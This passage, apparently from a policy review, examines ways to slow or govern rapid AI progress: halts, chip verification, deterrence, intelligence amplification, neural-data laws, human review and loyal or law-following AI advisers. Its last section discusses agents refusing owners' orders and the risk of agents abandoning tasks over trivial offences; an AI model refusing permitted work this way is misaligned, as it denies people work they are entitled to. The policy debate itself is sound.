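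Much of this dispute is about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI's help. Waiting periods and tests might be nearly enough if Amodei is right, but they would only postpone the loss of control if the project is right.

A halt would have the most serious drawbacks of any of these measures. Sick people would wait longer for treatments that AI might have found, and governments would need new powers to search for chips and restrict what scientists publish. Also, if chip makers kept working while AI development stopped, the first company to resume would have far more computing power than the last one had before the halt, and might make the sudden jump that the halt was meant to prevent. A treaty could avoid this by limiting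 chips too. Unexplained purchases of chips or electricity, or well-known researchers disappearing from public work, might indicate that a state had started a secret project.

### Agreements, chips and deterrence

Governments can agree on a slowdown only if each can check that the others are complying. Chan and colleagues recommend starting with smaller measures, such as sharing incident reports and agreeing on early-warning signs, while funding research into how to verify a larger agreement. The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline costs little and might prevent one country from mistaking another's accident for an attack, but it would not slow any country's AI development.

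Computing hardware is the best basis for verification, because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips and few companies can make them. Large data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips in a registered centre and check records of what they had run. Export controls already restrict China's access to advanced chips. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three further bills that Amodei supports. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require makers to be able to check where exported chips had ended up.

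Export controls on chips reduce chipmakers' sales and encourage the targeted country to make its own chips. Smugglers can also evade the controls. If a country's AI systems were much more capable than its known chips could explain, that would suggest the controls had failed, though better algorithms might also be the reason.

States could also threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. The threat of sabotage would deter any state from making such a bid.

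Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is easy to recognise. Better software could speed up AI progress in existing data centres, with little change visible from outside. A rival might therefore attack too late, or start a war over an ordinary training run. Chan and colleagues think states should clarify in advance whether and how they would use deterrence, and practise with war games. Clear limits would reduce the chance of a mistake, but a rival would also learn how far it could go.

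In *Import AI 473* (2026), Clark summarises "Freedom of Action", a strategy in which the research organisation RAND recommends that the United States keep as many of these possibilities open as it can. RAND describes seven possible strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a verified global moratorium and faster development with few restrictions. Under its version of deterrence, the United States would halt its own frontier development above set limits and then use every means, including force, to stop foreign programmes.

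The best strategy depends on things nobody yet knows, such as how close the danger is and whether states can restrain each other. A moratorium makes sense if they can, but would otherwise work only through coercion. RAND therefore advises spending now on safety research, tools to verify agreements and regulators who understand the technology, since these would be useful under several of the strategies.

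The weakness of keeping options open is that some become unavailable over time. A government that waited for proof of an intelligence explosion before choosing a moratorium might find that companies had already automated the research and rivals had stolen the results. RAND's strategy therefore needs dates or warning signs that would require the government to choose. Clark, who has an interest as an Anthropic co-founder, thinks the United States is in practice mostly following the acceleration strategy.

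### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Critics suspect that AI companies want regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Tests and resident evaluators would burden a small company more than they would Anthropic. A mandatory wait might also keep the leading company ahead, because a company in second place could no longer catch up by skipping precautions.

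In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for customers and investors is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. His objection is a reason against relying on Anthropic's voluntary measures, but it supports binding law if people outside the industry write it.

In Amodei's defence, his rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a modest model would be exempt. He also opposes provisions that a company seeking protection would normally want. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. He also says that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits.

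This answers only part of the objection, because few people outside the leading companies know enough to write the tests. A regulator could reduce the companies' influence by choosing and paying the auditors itself and by publishing its reasons for each decision. Chan and colleagues also warn about the government's motives, since a badly designed power could let it slow every company except a favourite. Courts and legislators should ask for an explanation if one company's models regularly get approved faster than competitors' similar models.

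### Rivals who do not comply

A US law can bind every company in the country, but a Chinese company could continue. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would cause a delay of about four months, which would fit within that lead. Lifland thinks a slowdown of several years would need an international agreement because it would outlast the lead.

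Supporters of pacing therefore have a good reply when they defend modest measures, but a weaker one when they defend long halts. They can point out that export controls might lengthen the American lead, and that better security would prevent a rival from closing it by theft. They also argue that the Chinese government has its own reasons to avoid losing control of AI. But the American lead gives China a reason to refuse a deal that would freeze it in second place, so negotiators might have to offer it something, such as a share in the benefits.

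Someone could always break an agreement to limit AI self-improvement, so it matters more how far a violator could get before others noticed. If inspectors checked every large data centre each month, a violator might gain a few weeks. That would rarely be decisive at today's pace, but during an intelligence explosion a few weeks could bring as much progress as a year or more does now, so inspections would have to become more frequent as AI research sped up.

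### Progress that inspectors cannot see

Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot track a better training method that a researcher has memorized. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every four and a half months. If that continued for two years, eight chips could do the work that now takes about 320. Any fixed limit on chips would gradually become too loose, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well.

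If researchers can learn which new methods work in the largest models only by running large experiments, most important progress will depend on data centres that inspectors can watch. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on this mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but small experiments may not show how well other methods will work in large models.

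Unfortunately, verification is easiest when it is least necessary. If progress needs large experiments, inspectors could detect them more easily, but a shortage of chips will slow an intelligence explosion anyway. If small experiments are enough, software could improve very quickly and leave little for inspectors to find. Agreements would then have to rely more on evaluators inside companies and on employees who were willing to report violations and legally protected if they did. Both would become less useful as AI replaced the employees, so this kind of verification would need to start while people still did enough of the research to know what was going on.

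## Measures that protect people's own power to decide

Measures that act on people and their institutions might make people better at judging what an AI system proposes, or freer to refuse it. Inspections and waiting periods restrain AI companies but do neither. Some of the measures that act on people would take decades, and others would work only if people adopted them before AI progress sped up.

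### Augmenting researchers during a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt AI development and use the time to augment researchers beyond Einstein's level. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they say these researchers would only need to be smart enough to work out how to build a superintelligence deliberately, whereas developers now "grow" systems they don't understand. They are very uncertain whether the plan would work and want people to explore other options too. They add that people who dislike augmentation can still support the halt and argue about the rest later.

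Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on raising human intelligence and writes online as tsvibt, calls for many people who are seven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. By chance, about one person in a trillion would be that intelligent, and only about 117 billion people have ever been born. He thinks humanity has "some decades" to solve the philosophical problems that safe AI raises, and that the people now alive could not solve them in that time.

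His preferred method is to make babies from cells whose DNA contains many variants linked to high intelligence. He thinks ordinary brain implants would add too little, and that even partial success with brain emulation might give AI developers a dangerous advance.

The genetic route would need a very long halt. Scientists still don't know how to put such a cell into a state from which a healthy baby can develop. If they solved this by 2032 and the first children were born in 2033, those children would turn 18 in 2051 and might begin serious research in the mid-2050s. If the research then took 10 to 20 years, a halt that started in 2027 would have to last about 40 years. Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations.

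Even ambitious plans for a slowdown are much shorter. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from Kokotajlo's team in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and superintelligence arrives in 2040, when a child born in 2033 would be seven. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, which shows that countries can maintain an agreement for decades, but North Korea left it and built a bomb. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, one such failure would be enough to defeat a halt.

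Another objection is that many of the augmented people would build AI. Benson-Tilsen accepts this risk in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) but thinks augmentation would reduce the danger overall. He argues that making people less intelligent would not make them safer, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one. He also argues that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, just as surgery takes more knowledge than wounding someone with a knife. He expects more intelligent AI researchers to see the danger more clearly, and other researchers to find it harder to dismiss warnings from people plainly more capable than themselves.

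The argument about less intelligent people is weak if AI companies are racing, because less able researchers would take longer to build a dangerous system. There is also evidence against the hope that understanding the risks will make researchers stop. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed already considered automated AI research one of the gravest risks, and companies are automating it anyway. A halt would keep more able people from joining an AI company, but they could still invent training methods that needed fewer chips, so the halt might be harder to enforce the better augmentation worked.

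Benson-Tilsen's case also depends on wide access, since a small augmented group might evade the majority's rules or drift away from the majority's values. He very roughly estimates that one selection method would cost $100,000 per baby. For the about 130 million babies born each year, that would come to $13 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's annual output. The first users would probably be rich families or children in a government programme. He acknowledges that the children could not consent. They would also grow up with a job already chosen for them, and any who preferred other work would have every right to refuse it.

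The plan is meant to let people direct machines more capable than themselves. If AI became able to progress ten times faster than it does now, that would matter little while the halt held. But if the halt failed for a year, AI would make as much progress as it now makes in a decade, while the children would have only one more year to grow up.

### Legal protection for the brain

Laws on brain data have the more limited aim of leaving people free to run their own lives. Chile acted early, amending its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets that record brain signals, to delete the data it held on Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment.

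The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, notes that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for unfair uses of neural data but cannot directly regulate medical devices. Several states have passed their own laws. Lost Coast Outpost's *Would You Trust Your Boss With Data About Your Brain?* (2026) lists Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Vermont and California, which has since added limits for employers.

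| Law or standard | Main requirement | Does it cover enhancement? |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution, 2021 | The law must protect brain activity and brain data | Not by name |
| Colorado, 2024 | Companies need consent to use neural data meant to identify someone | No |
| California, 2024 | People can limit how companies use their neural data | No |
| Connecticut and Montana, 2025 | Companies need consent to use or share neural data | No |
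| California, 2026 | Employers may collect nervous-system data only within limits | No |
| UNESCO's Recommendation, 2025 | Governments should protect consent, privacy and voluntary use | Yes, but it is not binding |

The limits on employers address devices that already exist. Lost Coast Outpost describes headbands that monitor the alertness of truck drivers and miners, and reports that a Chinese power company has sent workers home because of readings from sensors in their hats. The California bill, as it stood in August, let employers collect brain data for safety, so a fatigue monitor might still be legal.

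UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, governments should ban any direct or indirect pressure on people to use neurotechnology for enhancement, as well as enhancements that undermine dignity, identity or equal opportunity. A guide from three of UNESCO's national commissions adds that workers should be able to opt out at any time, and that healthy children should not use the technology to improve their performance.

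The ban on indirect pressure addresses Ball's fear that people will be unable to refuse augmentation, but it would be difficult to enforce. A government can punish a firm that orders its staff to get implants. But if the firm promotes its fastest workers, and they all have implants, it pressures the rest without ordering them to do anything. To protect workers without implants, the government would have to limit what employers may reward, which would also restrict people who wanted to use their implants.

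None of the state privacy laws covers makers that withdraw their devices, and neither Inside Privacy nor the commissions' guide lists a duty to keep supporting a device. Patients have needed such a duty before. FII Institute describes an Autonomic Technologies implant for severe headaches that worked well in placebo-controlled trials and received European approval in 2012. The company closed in 2019, and users lost technical support even though their implants still worked.

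A useful law could require each implant maker to set aside money for several years of support and to deposit its software and repair manuals with a third party, so that another firm could take over if the company failed. This would be harder for an implant that relied on an AI model in the company's data centre, because someone would have to keep paying to run the model. The law would also need to let users refuse an update and keep the old version. Otherwise, even a supplier that never withdrew an implant could change it without the user's consent.

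Governments are also considering how courts might use the technology. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) reports a UN warning that signals from a gaming headset could one day become evidence against the person who wore it. According to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), the Secretary-General wants states to ban compulsory lie detection and devices said to read memories or intentions, and to let people withdraw any consent they give. These recommendations don't bind governments either.

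Privacy laws that focus on brain data may protect the wrong information if AI can learn enough about people without reading their brains. California's definition of neural data excludes information that companies infer from other sources, such as how someone types. UNESCO's definition includes eye movements and heart rate when they can reveal a mental state. But the writing assistant in Jakesch's experiment shifted people's opinions through ordinary text, which limits on collecting brain data would not have prevented.

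Negotiators took about two years to write the Recommendation. If AI progress ran ten times faster, the technology would change as much in that time as it now does in twenty years. Broad rights, such as the right to refuse a device, would go out of date more slowly than definitions based on particular sensors.

### Decisions kept for people

Societies might reserve some decisions for humans even if AI would usually decide better. The strongest candidates are the use of force, changes to a constitution, and commitments that later generations could not undo, such as dividing up the resources of space. People would then still direct AI on the most important matters and keep the powers they would need to reclaim decisions they had handed over.

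Governments already reserve some decisions for humans. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. For other weapons, American military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each strike.

In September 2026 California extended protections for human judgement to ordinary work. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that new laws protect doctors' right to use their own judgement when AI assists with a patient, and bar lawyers from leaving core work such as drafting briefs to AI. Another law stops employers from dismissing or disciplining anyone based solely on an automated system. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that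 if an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information.

Requiring corroboration is stronger than requiring a signature, but a manager who has to corroborate a dismissal will look for evidence that supports it, and the same system may have supplied that evidence. A better rule would also make the manager hear the worker's side and record the best reason against the dismissal. Employers have a different complaint. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) quotes the state's chamber of commerce, which objected to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards".

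Human review can become a formality without anyone breaking a rule. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. At that rate, 300,000 reviews would take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 145 doctors for the two months. A company that saves that much money by rushing reviews has little reason to do them properly unless the law sets a minimum time or limits how many cases one person may review.

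Besides time, reviewers need some evidence that the AI did not select and the authority to refuse without being penalized. They should preferably form their own view before they see the AI's answer, because people readily adopt a confident wrong answer. Auditors could test whether reviewers are really checking by planting bad decisions among the others and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage.

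Much faster progress would leave less time for such reviews. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the past century's technology arriving at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would face the same decisions with a tenth of the time to think about them.

How much this matters depends on what happens if nobody decides. Sweden can change its constitution only if parliament votes for the change twice, with an election in between. If people need longer to think, the old constitution stays in force, so the protection would survive a tenfold acceleration. Leaders might still try to get around it by declaring an emergency. A claim on the resources of space would also stay in force while people decide, provided that nobody can take the resources in the meantime.

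The use of force is different because an attacker won't wait. In 1962 the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov persuaded his submarine's captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed timetable, he would have had less than an hour to do so. If weapons became fast enough, a country that required human approval might lose its forces before anyone could approve a response. Governments could preserve time for a decision by agreeing not to deploy the fastest weapons, or by building forces that could survive a first strike. Without such steps, they would probably still formally require human approval but let machines act before it came.

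### AI that works for the individual

People would not have to review everything themselves if other AI systems defended them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" that society should speed up the development of technologies that favour defence over attack. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. His examples include air filters and early warning systems against pandemics, secure software, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

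Buterin argues, partly on political grounds, that when attack is easy, people need a powerful authority to protect them, and that authority may come to dominate them. Small groups can live as they like if they can easily defend themselves, as Switzerland's mountains have helped it stay independent among stronger neighbours. His proposal therefore mainly protects people's freedom to run their own lives. He also favours closer links between people and computers, including brain-computer interfaces, because people who could work fast enough with AI would have less reason to let it do the planning.

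Software defences can be deployed faster than physical ones. AI can already find and repair software flaws in large numbers, so cyber defence might keep up with attacks even if progress ran ten times faster, but fitting air filters in every school and office would still take years. Defenders also have to protect every weak point, because an attacker needs only one. D/acc offers less help against gradual disempowerment, which involves no attacker.

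A personal AI adviser could help more directly by checking a contract, warning its user that a sales system was exploiting their loneliness, or negotiating with a company's AI. To be loyal in the way a lawyer is, it would need to put the user's interests above its supplier's. A legislature could impose that duty, forbid suppliers to take payment for steering users' choices, and let people move their records to a competitor. Running the adviser on the user's own computer would make secret changes harder, though the user would still depend on whoever trained the model.

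Loyal AI advisers could protect people from interference and help them direct other AI systems. But a person who always followed their adviser would have handed over their decisions, even if the adviser was loyal. The adviser could reduce this risk by presenting the best case against its own recommendation and leaving some choices to the user. Competing suppliers may not build advisers that do this, because many customers would prefer quick answers.

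AI advisers would improve along with the rest of AI, which gives them an advantage over every measure that relies on unaided people. But companies may keep their best models to themselves. If the public's models were six months behind and progress ran ten times faster, the gap would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Using the public's models to check the companies' models would then be like using a language model from before ChatGPT to check one from December 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build and test AI tools for decision-making now, so that the tools are in wide use before an intelligence explosion begins.

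Loyalty also needs a limit, since an AI that would do anything for its user would help that user carry out a coup. In "Law-Following AI" (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from their owners. They are especially concerned about agents that do government work. Law-following agents would refuse a president's order to arrest the opposition, as conscientious police officers might. This would restore part of the check on power that is lost when machines replace people.

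AI agents that refuse illegal orders would protect people's freedom and, indirectly, their power to choose who governs them. They would do little against a ruler who changed the law before giving the order, so this measure works best if people also keep control of constitutional change. Developers would have to build agents that reliably obey the law, which no one can yet guarantee for systems much more capable than people. Legislators would also have to decide how serious an offence must be before an agent refuses, or agents might abandon tasks over minor offences such as double-parking.

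Unlike human review, a refusal built into the agent would work as fast as the agent did. The law would have more trouble keeping up. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does today, a court that took three years to settle a case about an AI system would be ruling on technology that was out of date by the equivalent of 30 years of progress at today's pace. Agents could stop and ask a person whenever the law was unclear, but then they would again have to wait for someone with time to answer.
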